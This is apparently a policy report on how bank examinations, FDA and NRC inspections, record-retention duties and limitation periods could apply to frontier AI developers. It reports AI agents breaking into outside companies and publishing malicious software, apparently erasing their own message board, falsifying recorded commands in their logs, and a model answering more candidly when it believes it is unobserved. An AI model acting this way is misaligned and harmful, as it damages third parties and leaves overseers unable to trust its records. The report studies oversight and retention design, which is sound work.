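Federal bank examiners can ask for a bank's files without suspecting a violation, and they return every year or so even if they found nothing wrong last time. A bank can look healthy from outside until it can't pay its depositors, so Congress has long had officials read its records before that happens.

### How a bank examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, which dates from 1864, lets OCC examiners investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They can also examine affiliated companies to trace the bank's dealings with them. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could in theory lose its charter.

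A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires regulators to use this power to examine each insured bank on site at least once every 12 months. The interval can be 18 months for well-run banks with less than $6 billion in assets, a threshold that Congress doubled in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Banks pay for examinations through fees.

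Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), a handbook for its staff, the examiner in charge prepares for a visit by reviewing the bank's risks and customer complaints, discussing the scope with management and sending a letter requesting documents. The examiner then holds an entrance meeting, and the team tests transactions, reads files and interviews staff. If the results cast doubt on the bank's own controls, the team can run deeper tests. If an answer is surprising, the team can make a new request the next day, without a new resolution or negotiations over search terms.

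Examiners have a right to "prompt and unrestricted access" to directors, employees and documents of any type. The OCC also expects banks to avoid messaging software that deletes records before examiners can see them.

OCC teams work full time at the largest banks and carry out the required examination through narrower reviews of subjects such as credit cards or internal audit. Officials who spend years in a bank's offices may come to see its risks as its managers do. American Banker reported that a team of international regulators, whom Comptroller Tom Curry had asked to assess the OCC, wanted it to move resident examiners out of the biggest banks.

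Officials who visit once a year can miss incidents that develop within weeks. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after OpenAI's monitoring alert of June 27. A resident examiner who could read the company's alerts might have seen that one the same day, but might also have misjudged it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did.

Examiners can take up a new subject before their agencies have written rules about it. By June 2026, bank examiners were asking in routine examinations how banks used AI, what data it could reach, who could shut it down, and how banks checked AI suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors (Reuters, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, in The Daily Record). The banking agencies had updated their guidance on managing models in April, but the OCC said the guidance did not cover generative or agentic AI (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators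 are making AI a core focus*).

At an exit meeting, the examiner in charge tells management what the team found. The bank's directors receive a written report. Under the handbook, examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. A bank with a poor rating can lose its eligibility for the 18-month examination cycle.

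A "matter requiring attention" is the OCC's term for a problem that a bank must fix. Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners describe one problem, its cause, its possible consequences and the correction they expect. Management then names the people responsible for the correction and sets a deadline. If management cannot commit to a correction during the examination, it has 30 days after receiving the written finding to do so. Examiners normally check progress every quarter and close the matter only after confirming that the correction works. If the bank misses the deadline, the OCC can begin enforcement. Examiners can also record weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

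### How an examination differs from a subpoena

| | OCC examination | FTC civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar, or the OCC's judgement that an examination is needed | A possible unfair or deceptive practice, or a competition violation |
| Coverage | All the bank's affairs, including records, staff and work that suppliers do for it | The documents, answers, reports and testimony that the demand describes |
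| Cost of refusal | Enforcement by the OCC itself, including fines; up to five years in prison for corruptly obstructing an examination | Contempt, after a court order |
| Who can read the material | The OCC and other regulators, under strict secrecy rules | FTC staff and other agencies that promise confidentiality; some may become public in a lawsuit |

Banks also have a practical reason to cooperate. A bank needs its regulator's approval to merge or open branches, and it will deal with the same agency again next year. The recipient of a subpoena may never deal with the agency that issued it again, so it has more to gain from delay.

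This dependence gives examiners influence that courts rarely review. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) criticizes "regulation through supervision", in which examiners impose standards on individual banks without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. PwC advises banks, so it has an interest in lighter examinations, but the concern is serious. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts supervision only where no other form of regulation would work and the goal justifies the risk of giving officials such discretion.

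### Inspections in other sectors

The SEC can examine the records of registered brokers and investment advisers at any time, without a formal order. No statute requires it to visit every adviser on a fixed cycle, and in the early 2020s it examined roughly 15% of registered advisers a year. Examiners can interview staff, but they need a subpoena to compel sworn testimony. Selling shares to the public does not by itself make a company subject to these examinations. After a share offering, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to make disclosures to investors, but they would not have to admit SEC examiners.

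Under section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can make a financial firm pay for a report by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The regulator sets the questions and either approves the firm's proposed expert or appoints one itself. The report can cover any subject on which the regulator could demand information, and the firm's suppliers must give the expert reasonable help. The power does not cover privileged legal advice.

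A regulator that can't hire enough machine-learning engineers could use the same arrangement to bring in outside ones. But the firm pays the expert, who may hope for more work from it. Regulators can reduce this conflict of interest by appointing the expert themselves. A skilled person would take questions from the regulator and report to it, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to agree their questions with OpenAI.

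The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories under section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Its inspectors may enter at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. In a plant that makes prescription drugs, they can look at equipment, records, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs comply with the law. If the company delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats drugs from that factory as adulterated and bars them from interstate sale.

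Congress excluded from these inspections financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and research data that the rules on drugs and devices do not already open to the agency. If Congress copied the research exclusion into an AI statute, a developer could argue that its experiments on unreleased models were research and therefore exempt. Inspectors might then see the procedures for testing a model but not the results. The FDA also has a policy of not routinely asking for a company's internal quality audits, because the company might soften them if it expected inspectors to read them. AI developers might soften their internal risk assessments for the same reason.

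The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Under its rules, the plant's operator must give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors can see records, premises and activities related to the licence, but not unrelated matters such as the price at which the operator sells electricity. The commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, to reduce the risk of overfamiliarity.

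An inspector at an AI developer could have a staff badge and permission to read monitoring alerts, but she would also need access to the computer systems. She could not watch an AI agent act the way a reactor inspector can watch someone open a valve, because the agent's actions appear only in its logs.

### Banks' technology suppliers

The Bank Service Company Act might already give federal examiners some access to AI developers. If a bank hires another company to perform certain services, the banking agencies can examine that work as though the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The OCC says its examiners can see the supplier's records relevant to those services, and it sets an examination cycle of 24, 36 or 48 months.

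In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon office in Virginia to review its cloud business. According to the newspaper's sources, Amazon let them read certain documents on its own laptops but not take anything away. The agencies can therefore send examiners to a large technology company, but its staff may resist giving them the access a bank would.

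Whether the Act covers a developer depends first on what the developer does for the bank. The Act lists clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work, and the agencies have long treated data processing as covered. Suppose a bank sends customer files to OpenAI's servers, where a model checks them for signs of money laundering. This closely resembles the data processing that examiners already review, though OpenAI could argue that it only sells access to a general-purpose tool. The case for coverage is weaker if the bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer then performs no continuing service.

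Many banks buy access to models through a cloud company, which makes the cloud company the bank's direct supplier and the developer a subcontractor. The agencies could still argue that the developer performs part of the service, but the developer has more grounds to object.

Even if the Act applies, examiners can see only what is relevant to the bank's service. That would probably include how the developer protects the bank's data, controls changes to the model and responds to failures, and it might include safety tests of the version the bank uses. Examiners would find it hard to justify asking for records about the unreleased research model that most of the agents in the July incident ran on. They would have a better argument for records about shared systems. If the software store that the agents compromised also supplied the bank's service, examiners could ask for the logs showing whether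 altered software had reached it.

No banking agency appears to have announced an examination of a frontier developer under the Act. The purpose of such an examination would be to protect banks, so an OCC examiner who learned that an unreleased model could help design a weapon would have no obvious way to use that in a finding about a bank's money-laundering checks.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

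The Supreme Court treats entry to business premises more strictly than a demand for records. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector went to inspect an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. He had received no complaint about the business, which the agency's selection process had picked. The owner refused to let him into the working areas without a warrant. The Court sided with the owner, five to three, although the statute expressly authorised inspections.

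But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The agency could show a judge that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry. It did not need evidence that the business had broken the law. An AI regulator could satisfy this rule with a published schedule for visiting every developer above a certain size.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must give owners protections comparable to a warrant.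 To do so, it must tell owners that inspections will happen and limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that made them show guest registers to the police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It suggested a simple procedure in which police could serve an administrative subpoena, the owner could ask a judge to quash it, and police could guard the register in the meantime if they feared tampering.

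The majority also said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, which it did not regard as inherently dangerous. Lower courts have accepted other industries, including drug manufacturing.

AI developers would argue that their industry is too new to join that list, and that few laws apply specifically to them. The government's best reply is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case. The Court wrote that how long an industry had been regulated could not be the only test, since emerging industries such as nuclear power could otherwise never face warrantless inspections, however dangerous they were. Still, unlike nuclear operators, who work under detailed licences, developers do not need a federal licence to train a model. A court could well decide that AI development is dangerous but not yet closely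 regulated.

### What an AI inspection statute would need

Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by separating demands for records from entry to buildings. Inspectors could request logs, test results and interviews in writing, and a developer could take its objections to a judge before facing any penalty. The statute should set short deadlines for these objections and require the developer to preserve the disputed material until the judge rules. Copying an agent's logs on the day of the request would guard against tampering, as posting a police officer beside a hotel register does.

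Congress could require one inspection a year of every developer above a set threshold, with extra visits after serious incidents. If a developer refused entry, the inspector could get a warrant by showing a judge the schedule or the incident report. Congress could also authorise unannounced visits without a warrant on the *Burger* model, but including a warrant procedure would be safer in case a court rejected the warrantless visits. Resident inspectors would be easier to justify under a licensing system, in which developers agree to access as a condition of operating, though courts would still limit the conditions the government could attach to a licence.

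The statute also has to specify what inspectors can access. FDA inspectors can enter a factory, for example, but exclusions in the law withhold much of the research done there. An AI statute would have to mention internal models, agent transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and specify whether inspectors may run their own tests. It would also have to cover the cloud companies and contractors that hold the developer's records.

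Finally, Congress would have to decide which problems inspectors can order a developer to fix. OCC examiners can require action over a bad practice if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or presents a material risk to the federal fund that protects depositors. They can also act on substantive violations of banking law. Severe cybersecurity weaknesses can count as such practices, but only because of the financial damage they could do to the bank. If Congress borrowed this financial standard, an inspector might not be able to act on a weakness that endangered Hugging Face more than OpenAI.

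### Evidence on whether examinations work

Supervisors spend more time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision appear to cause trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by using banks' size rankings within each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. A bank of a given size may be among the five largest in one district but rank much lower in another. Records of supervisors' time showed that top-ranked banks received more attention even after the researchers allowed for size, complexity and risk.

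They then matched top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that extra supervision can reduce risk without much reducing a bank's growth or profits. However, the study compares banks that received more attention with banks that received less, so it cannot show what a first inspection of an unsupervised company would achieve. Banks also report losses in money every quarter, whereas there is no agreed measure of how risky an AI developer is.

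John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied the effects of a sudden loss of supervisory staff. In 1983 the regulator of savings institutions in several southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff chose not to move. Examinations became less frequent, and the affected institutions took more risks and later failed more often than similar institutions elsewhere. This happened during a period of deregulation and loose lending, which may have made the drop in examinations matter more than it would have in calmer years.

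Examiners can find problems and still fail to get them fixed, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Vice Chair Michael Barr reported in the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals in late 2021 but still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They brought up its interest-rate risk with management in October 2022 and issued a finding on it the following month.

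Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank failed. Greater legal access would have helped little, since they already had most of the relevant records. Citing the same review, PwC reports that Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours supervising the bank in 2022.

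The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have since argued that the failures of 2023 show the need to focus instead on material financial risks and spend less time on paperwork. Their rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) and in force since November 2, sets the standard that examiners must meet before ordering a bank to fix something. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

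Critics of the rule told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners need to act before the danger is obvious. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still mention such weaknesses as non-binding observations. Barr's review partly supports both sides. The bank's directors spent a lot of time responding to supervisors' findings, according to a passage PwC quotes. But the findings on liquidity and interest rates concerned the kind of financial risk that the agencies now want examiners to prioritise. Although a narrower standard might have freed staff to pursue those findings, it would not have made anyone escalate them sooner.

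The SEC failed in a different way with Bernard Madoff, who paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the agency received six substantial complaints about his business and carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of which uncovered the fraud. Its inspector general concluded in an August 2009 report that staff had never taken the basic step of checking with outsiders whether Madoff had made the trades he claimed.

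In one examination, staff in Washington drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for data on Madoff's trades but never sent it. Staff in New York, who began a similar examination without knowing about the first, asked for and received information from a financial institution through which Madoff claimed to clear trades. The institution reported no relevant activity in his account, but the staff did not follow up.

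An examiner who accepts only a company's own records can miss a fraud even if she has a right to see every file. Madoff could forge his own trading records but not those of the central depository that held the securities. When he gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository in 2006, he thought they would discover the fraud within days. He later told the inspector general that he was astonished when they did not check.

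## Duties to create and keep records

The SEC could have checked Madoff's claims against records kept by a depository he didn't control. Few outsiders keep records of what happens inside an AI developer, so officials usually depend on the logs the developer chose to make and keep.

A court can punish a company for withholding a record it has, but generally not for failing to produce one that doesn't exist, unless the company had an earlier duty to make or keep it. Written answers and testimony can only partly replace missing records, because they depend on what people remember, and no engineer can recall every command that OpenAI's agents ran in July.

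Financial regulators have long required brokers to keep records, whether or not they are under investigation. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) says that without the agency's main retention rule, it would be "impossible" to determine whether a broker that chose not to preserve records had obeyed the law.

### What brokers have to keep

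SEC Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to create certain records, including a daily list of trades, a note of each order and a file of customer complaints. Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep those records and many others. A duty to keep records achieves little if the firm can choose not to make them. For example, dealers in certain swaps must keep recordings of telephone calls about that business, but the SEC notes that this applies only to calls they choose to record.

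eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the government's online text of Rule 17a-4, sets a minimum of six years for ledgers and trading records. Brokers must keep most other records for three years, including business messages, written agreements and the working papers of internal audits. For the first two years, these records must be easy to get at. A broker keeps its minute books for as long as it exists, and its compliance manuals until three years after it stops using them. If it detects unauthorised access to customer information, it must keep its written account of the breach, the response and the recovery for three years.

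The SEC defends the longer retention periods on the ground that regulators can examine each broker only periodically, so records must be kept until the next examination and through any investigation that follows.

Brokers that store records electronically can use a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since the SEC amended its recordkeeping rule in 2022, they can instead use an ordinary system with a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must also be able to re-create the original record. Both kinds of system need a backup or an equivalent safeguard, and the broker must be ready to give examiners any stored record immediately. The SEC estimates from industry figures that an unerasable system costs $1.2 million a year, compared with about $120,000 for a large broker's audit-trail system.

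After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could not rule out that OpenAI's agents had edited their own message board. An audit trail of changes, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, could have settled the question. It would have helped less with the transcripts in which agents had made the recorded command differ from the one they ran, because secure storage also preserves false entries. To catch those, a developer has to record commands from outside the environment the agent controls.

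### Business messages on unapproved apps

Brokers must keep all communications that relate to their "business as such", including messages between colleagues. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it. The duty depends on what a message is about, so it can cover a text on a trader's own phone that discusses a deal.

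In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its staff had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email since at least 2018, and that it had not kept the messages. The staff included managers responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages. The firm paid the SEC $125 million, and the bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. During those years, the firm had often failed to search personal devices when it answered SEC subpoenas in other investigations. The missing messages may therefore have weakened those investigations.

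Dozens of similar cases followed. According to an SEC statement on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), 95 actions since fiscal year 2022 have led to $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. Compliance Week puts the combined SEC and CFTC total since December 2021 at nearly $3.6 billion, which overlaps with the SEC's figure.

The SEC's present leadership has turned against these cases, which it says identified no direct harm to investors. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that regulators argued that the messages are often impossible to recover and that their loss can impede investigations, while critics objected that firms paid tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in cases that alleged no direct harm. Both sides have a point, because nobody can now read the missing messages. The lack of proven harm is therefore weak evidence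 that they were harmless, but the SEC also could not show that they concealed anything serious enough to justify such fines.

SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, sent the SEC survey data in May in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). The SEC then put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Sidley notes that the SEC labels both proposals deregulatory.

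If a legislature copied the phrase into an AI statute, people would argue over its meaning there too. The legislature could avoid much of that argument by naming the messages it wants developers to keep, such as those about security alerts, failed safety tests and decisions to release a model.

### When deleting records becomes unlawful

Companies without a specific retention duty can usually delete files on their own schedule. In the United States, however, a company that can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit or an investigation must keep any relevant files and suspend their automatic deletion. A civil investigative demand or a preservation letter removes most doubt about whether this duty has begun, but the duty can begin earlier.

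Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party to a lawsuit failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and nothing can replace it, a judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

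By July 20, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company, so it almost certainly expected legal trouble. It is less clear whether OpenAI already had a duty to preserve records on July 6, when it apparently erased the agents' earlier message board. It knew then that its own systems had been seriously compromised but had not yet connected its agents with any attack on an outsider, so it could argue that the duty had not begun. Under a rule like the SEC's, the duty would have started with the first message on the board.

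18 U.S.C. 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section also covers people who act in contemplation of an investigation, so it can apply even if none has opened. Congress created the offence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the shredding of large quantities of Enron papers by Arthur Andersen, the energy company's auditor, as Enron was collapsing in 2001.

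The offence covers any "record, document, or tangible object". In *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors had used it against a fishing captain whose crew threw undersized grouper overboard. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, limiting tangible objects to things used to record or preserve information. A server that stores agent transcripts fits that description, and a drive that holds a model's weights probably does too.

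Section 1519 does not require anyone to keep records. A developer that deletes every agent log after 30 days to save money, with no investigation in mind, lacks the intent that the crime requires. Congress closed this gap for auditors by requiring them to keep the working papers from their audits of public companies, and the SEC set the period at seven years. No federal law imposes a similar duty on METR or other organisations that test AI models.

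### What AI laws require developers to keep

The new AI laws mostly concern documents that developers write about their models. Few cover the raw logs an investigator could use to check those documents.

| Law | What the developer must keep | For how long | Are raw logs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | No fixed period for the developer; 10 years after market release for a foreign developer's EU representative | No |
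| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards; data gathered on serious incidents | 10 years after market release; 5 years for incident data | Partly, through incident data and samples of test transcripts |
| California's SB 53 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | No |
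| Proposed federal FRONTIER Act | Audit reports; redacted information; assessment reports and supporting materials | Deployment plus 5 years for audit reports; 5 years for the rest | Only if they support an assessment |

The EU AI Act does require raw logs for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers will have to design these systems to record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months. Those duties have yet to take effect, and they don't extend to a developer's internal tests of a general-purpose model, even one able to break into other companies' computers.

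The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's text. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories' reports to the Commission's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and signatories must supply more if the office asks. A developer that had deleted its transcripts couldn't meet a later request, so signatories have a reason to keep them, though the Code doesn't say for how long. The ten-year period starts only when a model reaches the EU market, so it would never have started for the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack.

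SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to write and publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Their retention terms cover only the text that developers redact from these documents. Developers must keep that text for five years, which lets an official check later whether the redaction was justified, but the terms don't require them to keep the evidence behind the documents.

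New York's legislature passed a bill with a stronger rule in June 2025. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's and appear to have removed the duty to keep test records.

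In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Jay Obernolte's proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers would have to keep the full audit report for as long as they have a frontier model deployed, plus five years. But they could forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials, and could restrict note-taking. If a developer later deleted the logs that the auditor had read, the report might be the only evidence left.

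The very largest developers would also need regular assessments by a licensed verification organisation. The developer and the assessor would both have to keep each assessment report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. Those materials could include agent transcripts that the assessor relied on. They probably wouldn't include the far greater number that the assessor never opened, which are the most likely to contain an incident that everyone missed.

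The FRONTIER Act's penalties are also weaker for assessment records than for audit reports. A developer that failed to keep an audit report would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the section on assessments does not list failure to keep assessment records among the violations that carry fines. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, though an order would be of little use if the developer had already deleted the records.

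### Anthropic's review of its stored runs

Anthropic's disclosures show that raw logs can reveal incidents months after they happen. Two days after OpenAI first described the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its stored cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026).

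The three incidents involved six runs, all from exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

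The earliest incidents dated from April. Under a 30-day deletion rule, a review that began on July 23 could have covered only runs since June 23, so the records of the April runs would have been deleted. The records of the Mythos 5 run would probably have been deleted too, because Anthropic did these tests before releasing its models and published its safety report on Mythos 5 on June 9. At best, reviewers would have found records of the research model's run, in which Claude behaved least badly.

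Without the transcripts, the three victim organisations might never have learned that they needed to repair anything. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Their server logs might have recorded the break-in, and the public software registry might have kept details of the malicious package, but neither source would have contained Claude's reasoning.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The record of that run was more than six months old by then, so a six-month minimum like the EU's for high-risk systems would have let Anthropic delete it before finding the intrusion. A three-year minimum like the SEC's would have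 required the company to keep it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic ran the search itself, and its own model did much of the reading. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

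Keeping the transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct itself. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it called that claim too strong, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the stored transcript and added clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. If Anthropic had kept only its July report, it could not have run this test, and the weaker explanation would have stood. The experiment also required the model itself, which suggests that a retention rule for serious incidents should cover the version of the model involved as well as its logs.

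No AI statute required Anthropic to store these runs, though Anthropic says it "generally" keeps the transcripts of its benchmark tests. Another developer could lawfully delete such transcripts every month and then truthfully report that it had found no incidents.

### The costs of keeping more

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. The SEC estimates that an average broker spends about $5,000 a year on storing its records and 254 hours of staff time on preserving them. Firms with retail customers spend roughly 1,600 additional hours on account records.

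A frontier developer produces far more text, but text is cheap to store. Even if Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged a million tokens each, which is probably far too high, they would fill about two petabytes. At an ordinary cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost roughly half a million dollars a year. Backups and secure storage would multiply that, but a company that spends billions on computing could afford it. Searching the archive closely would cost far more, judging by the computing bill for the outside investigation of the July break-in.

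Privacy is a stronger objection when the logs contain users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and European law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted. A retention rule can avoid most of this conflict with privacy by covering only tests and the developer's own agents. Anthropic says its cyber evaluations run on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, but runs that go wrong can still collect strangers' data, as the Opus 4.7 runs did.

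Those same runs show the security risk of keeping records, since a transcript of a successful attack can contain working methods and stolen passwords. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. The longer a developer keeps such files, the more a single thief could take. The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the files, storing them away from its other systems and recording who opens them. Deleting the dangerous passages would be safer, but might remove what an investigator needs.

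Record-keeping duties may lead staff to write less down, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. Google's antitrust cases give some idea of how this happens. The company's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and in 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that it had wrongly left employees to decide which ones to save for an antitrust case. In another case the following year, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. At an AI developer, the same habit could leave colleagues uninformed as well as reduce the evidence available to regulators, because an engineer who raises a worry only by phone leaves nothing for the next shift to read.

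A duty to create particular records can prevent staff from keeping a decision off the record by discussing it over the phone. For example, a developer might be barred from restarting a suspended test until a named person has written down the reasons, the evidence and any objections. The note may still be uninformative, but officials could compare it with the alerts and agent logs, which software produces even when staff are worried about a lawsuit.

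Even what the model writes in those logs may depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic asked those questions after the run, so developers would still need to test whether a model reasons less openly during a run when it expects regulators to read its logs.

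## Limitation periods and how legislatures extend them

Stored records are of little use to a regulator if the deadline for bringing a case passes before anyone reads them. An American agency usually has five years from the violation to seek a penalty, so a company can escape the penalty by hiding the violation for that long. Congress has made exceptions for some wrongdoing that tends to stay hidden, such as bank fraud. California and New York made no such exception in their frontier AI laws.

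### The five-year default

The U.S. Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021) sets the default rule for federal penalties. Unless Congress has set another period, the government must start a case for a civil fine, penalty or forfeiture within five years "from the date when the claim first accrued". In *3M Co. (Minnesota Min. and Mfg.) v. Browner* (1994), a case about chemical imports, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the rule also covers penalties that agencies impose in their own proceedings.

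In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court considered when a claim accrues if the violation was hidden. The SEC had sued two managers at an investment adviser in 2008, alleging that between 1999 and 2002 they had secretly let one client trade in and out of a mutual fund in ways they denied to other investors. The SEC said it had discovered the scheme only in late 2003 and argued that the five-year limitation period should run from then.

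The Court unanimously disagreed. Judges often delay the start of the limitation period for private victims of fraud, who may have no reason to suspect it. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the SEC's job is to look for fraud, and that it can demand firms' records and pay whistleblowers. He also doubted that judges could work out when a large agency had "discovered" a fraud.

The Court therefore treated the SEC's access powers as a reason to give it less time. *Public Enforcement After Kokesh* (Velikonja, 2020) calls this a legal fiction because it assumes the government should discover every violation as it happens. The assumption is easier to accept for a stockbroker, whose records SEC examiners can read at any time, than for an AI developer that no federal agency routinely inspects.

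Under the doctrine of fraudulent concealment, a court may pause the limitation period if the defendant took further steps to hide the original wrong. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Gabelli* whether this doctrine can extend the government's five years, because the SEC had dropped the argument before the case reached the Court.

### Kokesh and the response of Congress

The SEC can also ask a court for disgorgement, an order that makes a defendant give up the profits of a violation. Before 2017 the agency assumed the five-year limit did not apply to these orders. In 2009 it sued Charles Kokesh over violations between 1995 and 2006. The trial judge limited the civil penalty to $2.35 million, the amount Kokesh himself had received within the five years, but ordered him to disgorge $34.9 million for the whole period, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2017).

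The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order, holding that disgorgement was a penalty, so Kokesh could keep most of what he had taken. Goodwin's *United States Supreme Court Limits SEC Disgorgement* (2017) sets out the Court's three reasons: judges ordered disgorgement for wrongs against the public, they did so mainly to deter, and some of the money went to the Treasury instead of to victims.

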